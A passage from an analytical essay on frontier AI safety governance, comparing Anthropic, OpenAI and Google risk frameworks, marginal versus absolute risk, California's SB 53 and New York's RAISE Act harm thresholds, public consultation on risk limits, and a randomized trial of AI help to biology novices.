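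Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for future models so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says it rejected this option because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Openly weakening a promise is better than keeping its wording but making it meaningless, because outsiders can see the change and object.

But a company that can't protect a model can still keep its promise by not building it. The security problem therefore supports the new policy only if stopping would do more harm than going ahead, which again depends on competitors.

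Anthropic's account also contains evidence in favor of firm commitments. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing its staff to develop better classifiers, and it found the ASL-3 protections feasible at reasonable cost. For more demanding safeguards, it now relies on a public roadmap whose goals it describes as nonbinding. An employee who wants to postpone a profitable launch because a safeguard is unfinished would have a stronger case if the goal were binding.

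Anthropic now allows itself to compare its models with other companies' models, though it has to publish its reasoning. This is also in tension with the first version of the policy, which left those models out of the baseline to prevent a race to the bottom.

### Adding up the risks

Marginal risk is what one developer adds to the risk that already exists, while absolute risk includes everyone's contribution. Suppose rivals' models add 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a developer's new model would add another 0.5. A marginal limit of 1 point would allow the developer to release the model, but an absolute limit of 1 point would not, because the total would be 4.5 points.

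Suppose instead that five developers each add 0.9 points. All five pass the marginal test, but together they also add 4.5 points, four and a half times the risk that the absolute limit allows. To keep the total at 1 point, each developer could add only 0.2, and all of them would have to add less if a sixth joined. No company can impose this division on the others, so this approach needs a regulator or an agreement.

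An absolute limit has a weakness too. In the first example, the total would be 4 points even if the developer withheld its model. The limit would require the developer to give up the model's possible benefits to remove a ninth of the risk, while its rivals carried on.

Both examples assume that risks add up. This is roughly true of small, independent risks, since five separate chances of 0.9% give a combined chance of about 4.4%. The assumption fails when one model can substitute for another. Suppose each of five models would add 4.5 points on its own, but an attacker needs only one of them. The total is still 4.5 points, and withdrawing any single model leaves it unchanged, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing. The first company to release would have failed the marginal test and the next four would have passed, so the test gives companies a reason to wait until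 another company has raised the risk.

The examples also assume that a release does not affect how rivals behave. On that assumption, withholding the 0.5-point model always makes the world at least slightly safer. Anthropic's argument depends on rejecting this assumption. The table shows how the result changes if the developer's decision shifts the rivals' risk by 0.8 points.

| Effect on rivals | Total risk if the developer withholds the model | Total risk if it releases the model | Effect of release |
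|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 higher |
| Rivals are more careful if the developer stays at the frontier | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 lower |
| Rivals hurry to catch up with the new model | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 higher |

Releasing the model makes the world safer only if withholding it would raise the risk from rivals by more than the 0.5 points the model itself adds. Anthropic has some evidence that it can influence rivals for the better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later adopted similar biology classifiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says that other companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic.

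The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Both effects may be real, and the table shows that the answer depends on their relative size.

A company that left the industry would probably lose its researchers and its influence, but one that delays for six weeks may lose very little. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing its development, including by pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). One company's caution may not have caused the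 other's, since OpenAI was responding partly to its own incidents. But these decisions count against the assumption that rivals will always speed ahead when one company slows down.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. The difference resembles the two columns of Anthropic's policy, with a modest step for the company and a larger one for the industry. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. If it did and no rival pulled ahead during that time, that would be useful evidence about how much a company can safely do alone.

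### How the three companies count their rivals

OpenAI had a clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Google's framework has a looser provision. The table compares the terms on which each company may rely on rivals' conduct.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals' conduct counts | Industry-wide risk is high, and the company relies partly on its own small share of it to justify going ahead | The company has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The company is judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable |
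| Limit on the total risk | None | Relaxing safeguards must not "meaningfully" increase it | None |
| Duty to stay safer than the rival | None in general | Yes, with information to prove it | None; for security, matching similar models can be enough |
| Disclosure | A comparison with rivals, and its role in the decision | A public acknowledgement of the change | None specified in the provision |

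OpenAI's conditions are the strictest as written. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop 55% and still be more protective than the rival.

The condition on total risk is then the main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. If 900 of 1,000 attackers use the rival's model, 450 of them get help. Of the 100 who use OpenAI's model, five get help under the old safeguards and 45 under the new ones. The total rises from 455 to 495, or about 9%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether that would be a meaningful increase. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival strengthens its own.

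OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Only the clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge a change publicly and stay ahead of the rival, so a company that wanted to avoid attention might prefer to rely on the baseline. OpenAI could use the rewrite that Constantin reported to apply the same conditions to both.

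Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a collective-action problem a year before Anthropic did. In its current framework, Google calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and says that certain safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This argument is most convincing for the theft of model weights, because if five companies have equally dangerous models and four guard them perfectly, a thief can still steal the fifth company's.

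It is less convincing for safeguards on a popular product, which can stop an impulsive or poorly informed attacker who would not look for an alternative. Google's provision nevertheless covers both. Google reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by frontierrisk, finds that the framework as a whole still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That is a particular problem here because Google has a commercial interest in finding its rivals' safeguards weak.

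Calling safety a public good also suggests a different remedy, a law or agreement that binds everyone, which is the usual response when a public good such as clean air is undersupplied. One factory can't clean the air while others pollute, but that is a poor reason to let it decide how much pollution it may add. Anthropic partly agrees, and its policy requires it to report what it has done to encourage regulation whenever it relies on marginal risk.

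### The arms-race argument

Governments and companies similarly argue that the United States must not move slowly if China will build powerful AI anyway. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such appeals lower safety standards and let technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable. Their main concern is the military use of general-purpose models, but they also criticise developers' safety frameworks for leaving terms such as "catastrophe" undefined and for not justifying their targets through public deliberation.

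They rely on the example of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr lived through a real arms race, yet he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power based on the risks people accept in everyday life, about one death per 10,000 people per year. He also held that technologists in a democracy should only estimate the risk, and that a society that lets its experts decide what risk to accept is behaving like an autocracy.

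Khlaaf and Myers West add that lowering standards for the sake of national security may make a country less secure. General-purpose models can bring new weaknesses into military systems, for example through tampered training data or software from outside suppliers, so a country that hurries to adopt them may give its adversaries more to attack.

The best reply is that a safety limit set without regard to rivals can lead to more deaths. Suppose a hostile state will soon have a model that can break into hospitals and power stations. A domestic model that finds and repairs the same flaws might prevent more harm than it causes, even if its safeguards are imperfect. Regulators have long compared technologies with their alternatives, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. Starr's example is also less decisive than it looks, because the superpowers were competing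 mainly over weapons, so strict limits on civilian power stations did little to set the United States back in the race.

Someone who invokes an arms race to justify weaker safeguards has to show that the race increases the harm of a false alarm by a larger factor than the harm of a missed danger. A race makes a false alarm worse because needless safeguards cause delay, which may give an adversary an advantage. Suppose a missed danger would otherwise be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so that safeguards are justified once the probability of danger reaches 1%. If a race triples the harm of a false alarm and changes nothing else, that threshold rises to about 3%. But a race can also make a missed danger worse, since an adversary might steal the model or exploit its flaws. If that harm triples as well, the threshold returns to 1%.

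Companies are badly placed to show this. They know little about foreign programmes, and a frightening account of a rival helps them sell their products and resist regulation. A government has intelligence agencies and, in a democracy, can lose an election over its decision. The reply to Khlaaf and Myers West therefore supports a government openly accepting extra risk more than it supports a developer doing so by itself. The reply also applies to particular uses. The need to defend power stations may justify giving a model to their defenders, but it doesn't justify selling it to everyone.

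### Benefits as a justification

Anthropic must also explain in each risk report whether and why a model's benefits justify its risks. Google may accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI's list of factors for judging safeguards doesn't include benefits, though the people deciding whether a risk is "sufficiently" small may well consider benefits anyway.

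Ignoring benefits would be a mistake. Anyone who sets an evidence bar has already put some value on the good that a withheld model would have done. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved into AI because he thought it would speed up that work. If he is right that AI would speed it up, a delay could leave people to die of diseases that a model would have helped to cure. Their deaths matter as much as deaths in an attack, though the people who die are harder to identify.

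Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose it also speeds up medical research enough to save 3,000 lives a year. If the company simply adds up the expected lives lost and saved, it should release the model.

But the people who gain may not be the people at risk. If the new treatments reach only one billion of the world's eight billion people, while everybody faces the same danger from an attack, then 875 of the 1,000 expected deaths would be among people who gain nothing. A company that reports only the total conceals this. It should at least state who is likely to benefit and who is likely to bear the risk.

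Nobody has asked these eight billion people for their consent, and nobody could. A developer's customers consent to use its product, but they can't consent for their neighbours. Requiring everyone's consent would also rule out most power stations and airports. The patients who would have to wait for a cure haven't consented to the delay either. Authorisation by accountable governments is the nearest practical substitute, although an American government represents only a small minority of those at risk.

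Simple addition can also let small conveniences outweigh deaths. A model that saves 100 million office workers ten minutes a week saves about 870 million hours a year, or more than 1,200 lifetimes of 80 years. Few people would accept 1,000 deaths in exchange. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a way of valuing harm that avoids this result. Under this approach, which Starr associated with individuals, a year of disability for one person is worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. A developer that used it could count saved lives against expected deaths, but would give far less weight to saved minutes.

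A company can also usually delay a model's release rather than withhold it for ever. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, but depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. This makes benefits a weaker excuse for avoidable risk. In the medical example, suppose a three-month delay lets the company add safeguards that halve the danger. During the delay, the model fails to save 750 lives but also avoids 250 expected deaths, for a net loss of 500 lives. The safeguards then prevent 500 expected deaths a year, which makes up for that loss within a year of the later release. Benefits can justify only the risk that remains after the company has taken such precautions, much as British nuclear operators must keep reducing a tolerable risk until further measures cost far too much.

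It also matters when a developer weighs risks against benefits. In version 2.2, Anthropic said that it had done so when it designed its standards, before it had a model that needed the stronger protections. It now weighs them again in every risk report, when it has finished models to sell. If it accepted one expected death for every three lives saved, a model ten times as useful could be ten times as dangerous, and the yearly chance of the attack could rise by a percentage point. More capable models will probably be more useful, so a rule based only on this ratio would permit more and more danger. A fixed ceiling on absolute risk would prevent that, though it might sometimes block a model whose expected benefits exceeded its expected harms.

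Anthropic refers to benefits to the world, which seems to exclude its own profits. But when it relies on marginal risk, it may also count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. That ability depends on money, so revenue can still enter the calculation indirectly.

Much of this would be double counting. If a customer gains $300 from using a model and pays $200 for it, the benefit before costs is $300, and adding the $200 the company receives would count part of that benefit twice. Safety research is a real benefit, but the company should count what the research achieves, not the income that could have paid for it. If a model earns $10 billion and 3% goes to safety research, the company should count only what that $300 million accomplishes that nobody else would have done.

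Profits also benefit shareholders, and an economist would give them some value. But shareholders chose to invest and most of the people at risk did not, so profit is a weak reason to endanger them. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, but says it doesn't always do so. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, which gives its executives another reason to see large benefits in a release. Anthropic could reduce that influence by having economists and doctors with no stake in the company estimate the benefits before its executives see the results of the danger tests.

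## Harm limits set by legislatures and public consultation

Elected legislators have begun to make a few of the judgements that developers used to make alone. California enacted a law on severe AI risks in September 2025, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both specify how many casualties or how much damage make a harm catastrophic, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable or what a model must be able to do before its developer has to act.

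### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers that also earn over $500 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute as reproduced by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

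This definition contains several value judgements besides the two figures. A serious injury counts as much as a death, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people qualifies and one that kills 50 does not. Harm from separate incidents is not added together, so if a model helped poisoners kill five people in each of 40 attacks, 200 people would die without any incident reaching the limit. The law also excludes cyber attacks that people supervise closely, however costly they are. Anterola and colleagues applied the law's $1 billion figure to ransomware and fraud, much of which is probably closely supervised.

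Legislators also chose a baseline when they excluded from the definition any risk from information that the public can get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers build on). The baseline therefore includes textbooks and websites but not rival models, much as in Anthropic's first policy. It can still change over time, because someone might copy a model's answer onto an ordinary website.

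The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains why the law covers these three kinds of conduct. An expert group appointed by the governor had advised legislators to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines, and the committee thought each kind of conduct had previously required expert knowledge. But its discussion of the definition gives no reason for choosing 50 people instead of 10 or 500. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at more than 100, according to another analysis by the committee.

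### New York's lower figure and weaker law

New York also halved its figure. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments, which were enacted in 2026. The table compares the text as first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended text, its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

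| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Harm must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

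The amended law covers smaller disasters but requires less of developers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as focusing on transparency and reporting instead of restricting deployment. Suppose a developer foresees that its model could help a terrorist kill 150 people. The first version prohibited the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, while the amended version allows release once the developer has published its assessment and applied the safeguards its own framework calls for.

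By removing the ban, the amendments also left developers to decide how much risk is too much. The first version didn't define "unreasonable", but the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, and judges would gradually have given the word a meaning.

Both states halved the casualty threshold, from 100 people to 50, but left the damage threshold at $1 billion. If the two thresholds in each definition represent equally bad outcomes, which neither state claims, one casualty was equivalent to about $10 million in damage before the change and about $20 million after it. This doubling may be an accident of drafting.

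### What the legislators left to developers

Of the seven value judgements in a capability threshold, the two states made some and left the rest almost untouched.

| Judgement | What the laws settle | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyber attacks, loss of control | Whether to track other harms |
| How severe they must be | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Whether to act on smaller harms |
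| Whose harm counts | Anyone's, wherever they live | Whether to give some groups extra protection |
| What baseline to use | Information available without a foundation model | How to measure the difference |
| What probability is too high | Only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" | The acceptable probability |
| How much evidence is enough | Almost nothing | The tests and the burden of proof |
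| What happens at the threshold | Duties to publish, report and follow the framework | The safeguards and whether to release |

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Two companies could both comply even if one required safeguards when the yearly chance of a catastrophe exceeded one in 10,000 and the other only when it exceeded one in ten.

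The laws make voluntary promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes it harder to ignore a threshold just before a launch. But the penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to loosen the framework's wording, since a developer that promises little has less to violate.

A developer can also change the wording, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If it raised a threshold 14 days before releasing a model, it could wait until 16 days after the release to explain why. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection in the meantime. A developer that redefined "significant" and then announced that its model gave "no significant help" might violate the ban, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

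SB 53 requires developers to explain their approach but does not specify how much risk they should aim for. The legislature has therefore endorsed an arrangement in which companies choose and disclose their limits, without endorsing the limits themselves. One could argue that developers' thresholds still have indirect democratic endorsement, since elected legislators knowingly left the choice to them. Legislatures often delegate decisions, but when they delegate to an agency, they usually tell it what to aim for and can hold its officials to account.

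The European Union leaves a similar choice to companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for them to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it define their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. They must justify these criteria, not just describe them, so a regulator can question a weak reason. But no European parliament or voter has approved a particular probability of disaster under the code either.

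Outside audits could make any of these systems more reliable. New York's bill originally required them, and an earlier version of California's would have required them from 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither final law kept the requirement, although California's expert group had recommended independent audits. SB 315, a bill in Illinois, also includes an audit requirement. Audits would help most with the evidence, since an auditor can check whether a company ran its tests properly and followed its rules. But an auditor could still find a company fully compliant with its own one-in-ten limit.

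California has no scheduled review of its harm figure. The yearly updates that the state's technology department must recommend cover only the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of its law in the yearly reports it must produce from 2028, so it could reconsider the figure of 50.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

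Even the judgement legislators did make has had limited influence on developers' main safety policies. Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance frameworks.

An attack that killed 200 people would be far above California's limit but far below anything that could destabilise the world. A company can reasonably want its main policy to concentrate on the worst dangers, and SB 53 does not forbid a second document. But if the company's leaders use the main policy to decide whether to release a model, the limit set by the public's representatives will have affected the company's documents more than its release decisions.

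OpenAI words the High threshold for biology almost identically in its two documents, although the one for regulators uses a far lower harm figure (50 deaths instead of thousands). The lower figure would normally produce a lower capability threshold, since a weapon that kills 60 people is usually easier to make than one that kills 5,000. OpenAI might reply that the threshold was already low enough to cover the smaller harm. If so, it could publish the reasoning that connects 50 deaths to that level of ability, so that regulators can see whether their figure had any effect.

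### What consultation has asked so far

Companies can also consult the public without a statute requiring it. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies agreed that they should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society groups and the public take part in assessing risks. A company can therefore keep this promise by explaining that the public takes no part.

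In the months after the summit, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a survey of experts and a public consultation, which they report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. For the survey, they invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 (about 44%) took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every question was optional, and about 160 people answered the first one, but only about 127 answered the one on who should set thresholds.

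The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They worried that conflicts of interest would influence the process and that companies would underestimate their risks. Most thought companies should publicly disclose when they cross a threshold. The experts did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, which is the decision that depends most on values.

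A chart of the experts' answers seems to list the options for each question in order of support. Academic and research institutions come first among the groups that should give input, and the public comes last of six, below AI companies. People's preferences also come last among nine ways to justify a threshold. An option could come last without most experts opposing it. A survey of experts is also likely to favour expert judgement.

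The public consultation let anyone, including a nurse or a farmer, raise points that the 166 experts might have missed. An open call can do this well because it takes only one person to notice an overlooked danger. But it can't show how common a view is, because respondents choose themselves and usually have a strong interest in the subject. Schuett and colleagues summarise the two exercises together, so their finding that "participants generally agreed" is weak evidence of public opinion.

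The survey's 13 questions covered who should set thresholds, how, and what should follow when a model crosses one, but not how many deaths would be too many, or at what probability. Several companies have consulted the public more directly, but mainly about how models should behave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow.

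Asking people to choose a risk limit would be harder, because their answer can depend on how the question describes the risk. Many regulators already use a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which sounds tiny. Applied to all eight billion people, it means 8,000 expected deaths a year. Someone might accept the first description of the same risk and reject the second. A fair survey would show people both and ask what they expect to gain in return.

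### How much power each process handed over

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such efforts, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has transferred to a democratic process. They define a democratic process as one in which the participants are equal in some way at an essential stage, as voters are in an election or members in a citizens' assembly.

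At level 0, the authority decides alone. At level 1, it chooses when to consult the public and how to use the answer. At level 2, the public process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance. At level 3, the authority can't veto a decision that is feasible and within the agreed scope. At level 4, a stated event, such as the release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

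The scale was designed mainly for citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, but it can also cover legislation if a vote by elected representatives counts as a democratic process. The table applies the scale to the cases above.

| Process | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks | 0 | Company leaders choose the thresholds |
| Seoul commitments | 0 | A company may take advice from governments without involving the public |
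| OECD expert survey | 0 | The participants were chosen for their expertise |
| OECD public consultation | 1 at most | Anyone could advise, but no authority had to respond |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1 | Anthropic decided how to use the results |
| Harm figures in California and New York | 3 | The figures bind companies for the purposes of the law |
| Capability thresholds under the same laws | 0 | Each developer sets its own |

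The two state laws therefore appear at both level 3 and level 0. They dictate which risks companies have to write about but let the companies decide when they have to act.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority can bind itself to a poorly made decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if someone can manipulate the process. For example, if a developer promised to obey an open online poll on its biology threshold, a rival or a hostile government could pay people to vote. For a binding decision, a group chosen by lot and given several weeks to hear evidence from opposing experts would be safer.

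### Harms that cross borders

A pathogen or malware released in one country can spread to every other. California has about 39 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population, so its legislature doesn't represent most of the people at risk, and those in other countries had no say in setting the limit at 50 casualties.

This is a good reason to want wider agreement, but a weak reason to leave the choice to developers, whose boards represent even fewer people. SB 53 also counts casualties anywhere, so it gives Californians' lives no more weight than those of foreigners. The practical danger is that companies will move to wherever the limit is loosest. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

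A citizens' assembly could also draw its members from the whole world. A group of 1,000 chosen in proportion to population would include about 42 Americans, five of them Californian. It would be far more representative of the world's population than any state legislature, but it could not enforce its decision. Governments could give it some influence by agreeing in advance to adopt its limit or publish their reasons for refusing.

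### What the public can decide without technical training

One argument against asking the public to set capability thresholds is that most people can't judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a virus. Their ideas about AI may also come from films or advertising.

Passengers can say how safe they want flying to be, and engineers can then work out what that requires of an aircraft. The same division would let the public set the acceptable level of harm from frontier AI and leave experts to translate it into capability thresholds. This fits Schroeder's view that scientists who have to rely on values should rely on the public's, and Starr's view that technologists should only estimate the risk. The disagreement among the OECD's experts also suggests that expertise doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable.

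Translating a harm limit into a capability threshold also takes value judgements. Suppose a panel decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Ten experts examine a model, and seven of them think it is within the limit. The model would probably pass if the panel wanted to be 60% sure, but it would fail if the panel wanted to be 90% sure. The panel therefore has to choose at least two figures, the limit and the confidence it requires, or the experts will choose the second for it.

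According to OECD.AI's summary of the 2025 summit workshop, several participants found it hard to convert risk thresholds into capability thresholds, and uncertainty about risk modelling had led to diverse approaches. Two honest teams could start from the panel's limit and set different capability thresholds, one at "can troubleshoot a failed experiment" and the other at "can replace a specialist".

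A second meeting of the panel would reduce this problem. The experts could present a draft threshold, explain which assumptions affected it most, and estimate its drawbacks, such as how many biologists would lose access to useful answers. The panel might then raise or lower its limit. It should do so before anyone knows how the next model has scored, for the same reason that a developer should. At least some of the experts should work outside the company whose model is being assessed.

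Setting harm limits through legislatures and public consultation is probably the most workable way to give thresholds democratic endorsement. It works when people can state the harm in terms they understand, such as deaths from an attack. It works less well for the automation of AI research, where the threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress and nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths would follow. For that threshold, the public could still decide what outside review a company must accept before continuing.

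### Lobbying

Companies can influence a legislature as well as their own staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The new maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion.

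Legislators made these changes on 5 September, six days before the committee heard the bill, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The state senate's 37 to 0 vote, listed in the same document, is therefore better evidence of support for the general idea than for the final terms.

The harm figure moved in the other direction, from 100 people to 50, which brought more risks within the law. The change doesn't appear in the list of concessions. Opponents may have cared less about the definition of catastrophe once the duties attached to it were light. If legislators attach a ban on release to the figure, companies will probably fight over it much harder.

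Lobbying of a legislature at least leaves a record. The committee lists the bill's supporters, including Anthropic, labour groups and civil society groups, and its opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anyone can compare versions of the bill and ask a representative to defend the changes. When a developer's sales staff argue for a looser threshold at an internal meeting, outsiders usually can't learn who argued for what.

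Elected officials can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with lobbying. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Voters can hold both the governor and the legislators responsible, though they are unlikely to vote on this issue alone. A citizens' panel chosen by lot would be harder to lobby, because its members don't need campaign donations and companies can't know in advance who they will be. But companies could still try to influence which experts the panel hears.

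### Consultation that changes nothing

A company can consult thousands of people and then do what it had already planned. Anthropic used the results of Collective Constitutional AI to train a research model, but according to Ovadya and colleagues, it used only one clause to train a model that it deployed. Anthropic never promised more, and a company may learn from an early experiment how to run the next one. But people who gave their time might reasonably ask what difference they made.

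Public consultation that has no influence on the limit can be worse than no consultation, because the developer may cite it as evidence of public approval. Suppose a representative panel of citizens recommends a risk limit of one in 100,000 and the developer adopts one in 1,000. The developer could truthfully say that it "consulted a representative group of citizens", even though its limit allows 100 times as much risk as the panel recommended. The developer should have to publish the panel's recommendation alongside its decision.

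Moving to level 2 would help more. Before the panel met, the developer would announce that the panel's limit would apply by default and specify the grounds for a veto, such as a legal conflict or a requirement that no known safeguard could meet. Competitive pressure should not be one of those grounds, since it could be used to reject almost any limit. The board would have to vote openly to reject the panel's figure and could not let it lapse.

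A company can abandon even a sincere promise of this kind, and Anthropic has already replaced one set of firm commitments with weaker ones. A legislature could make the process harder to abandon by writing it into law. For example, it could require a citizens' panel to review the harm figure every three years, and require developers to show how their capability thresholds follow from that figure. The second requirement would matter more, because a new figure has little effect if developers keep the same thresholds.

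## Judgement in a research community and inside a developer

A harm limit set by a legislature or a citizens' panel is of little use until someone finds out what a model can do. Researchers at universities and nonprofits study this, as do the companies that sell the models. In 2025, both groups wanted to know whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models help. The researchers who ran the largest trial so far found no significant difference between novices with and without the models.

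### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. From June to August 2025, participants could spend up to 156 hours working alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

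The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. With so few completions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size in either direction.

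Most of the other results favoured the models. For example, 68.8% of the people who had them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with the models reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a novice with the models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

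Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* contrasts this result with the precautions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced in 2025. The comparison is unusually direct for Anthropic because the trial included Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with ASL-3 protections, running without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four in five came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they were also similar to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold.

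### Why both conclusions can be right

By convention, researchers claim an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This is the kind of shared convention Wilholt has in mind. It protects readers from false discoveries, but much less from missed ones. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected this only about 36% of the time. They had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without the models and 40% with them.

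A developer has to decide whether danger is likely enough to justify safeguards. Under the A/(A + M) rule, the probability required depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The table shows the probabilities implied by the trial's published intervals, assuming the uncertainty is log-normal.

| Smallest uplift that counts as significant | Chance that uplift on a typical task is at least this large | Chance that uplift on the core sequence is at least this large |
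|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 30% |
| 2 times | 13% | 7% |
| 3 times | 1% | Under 1% |

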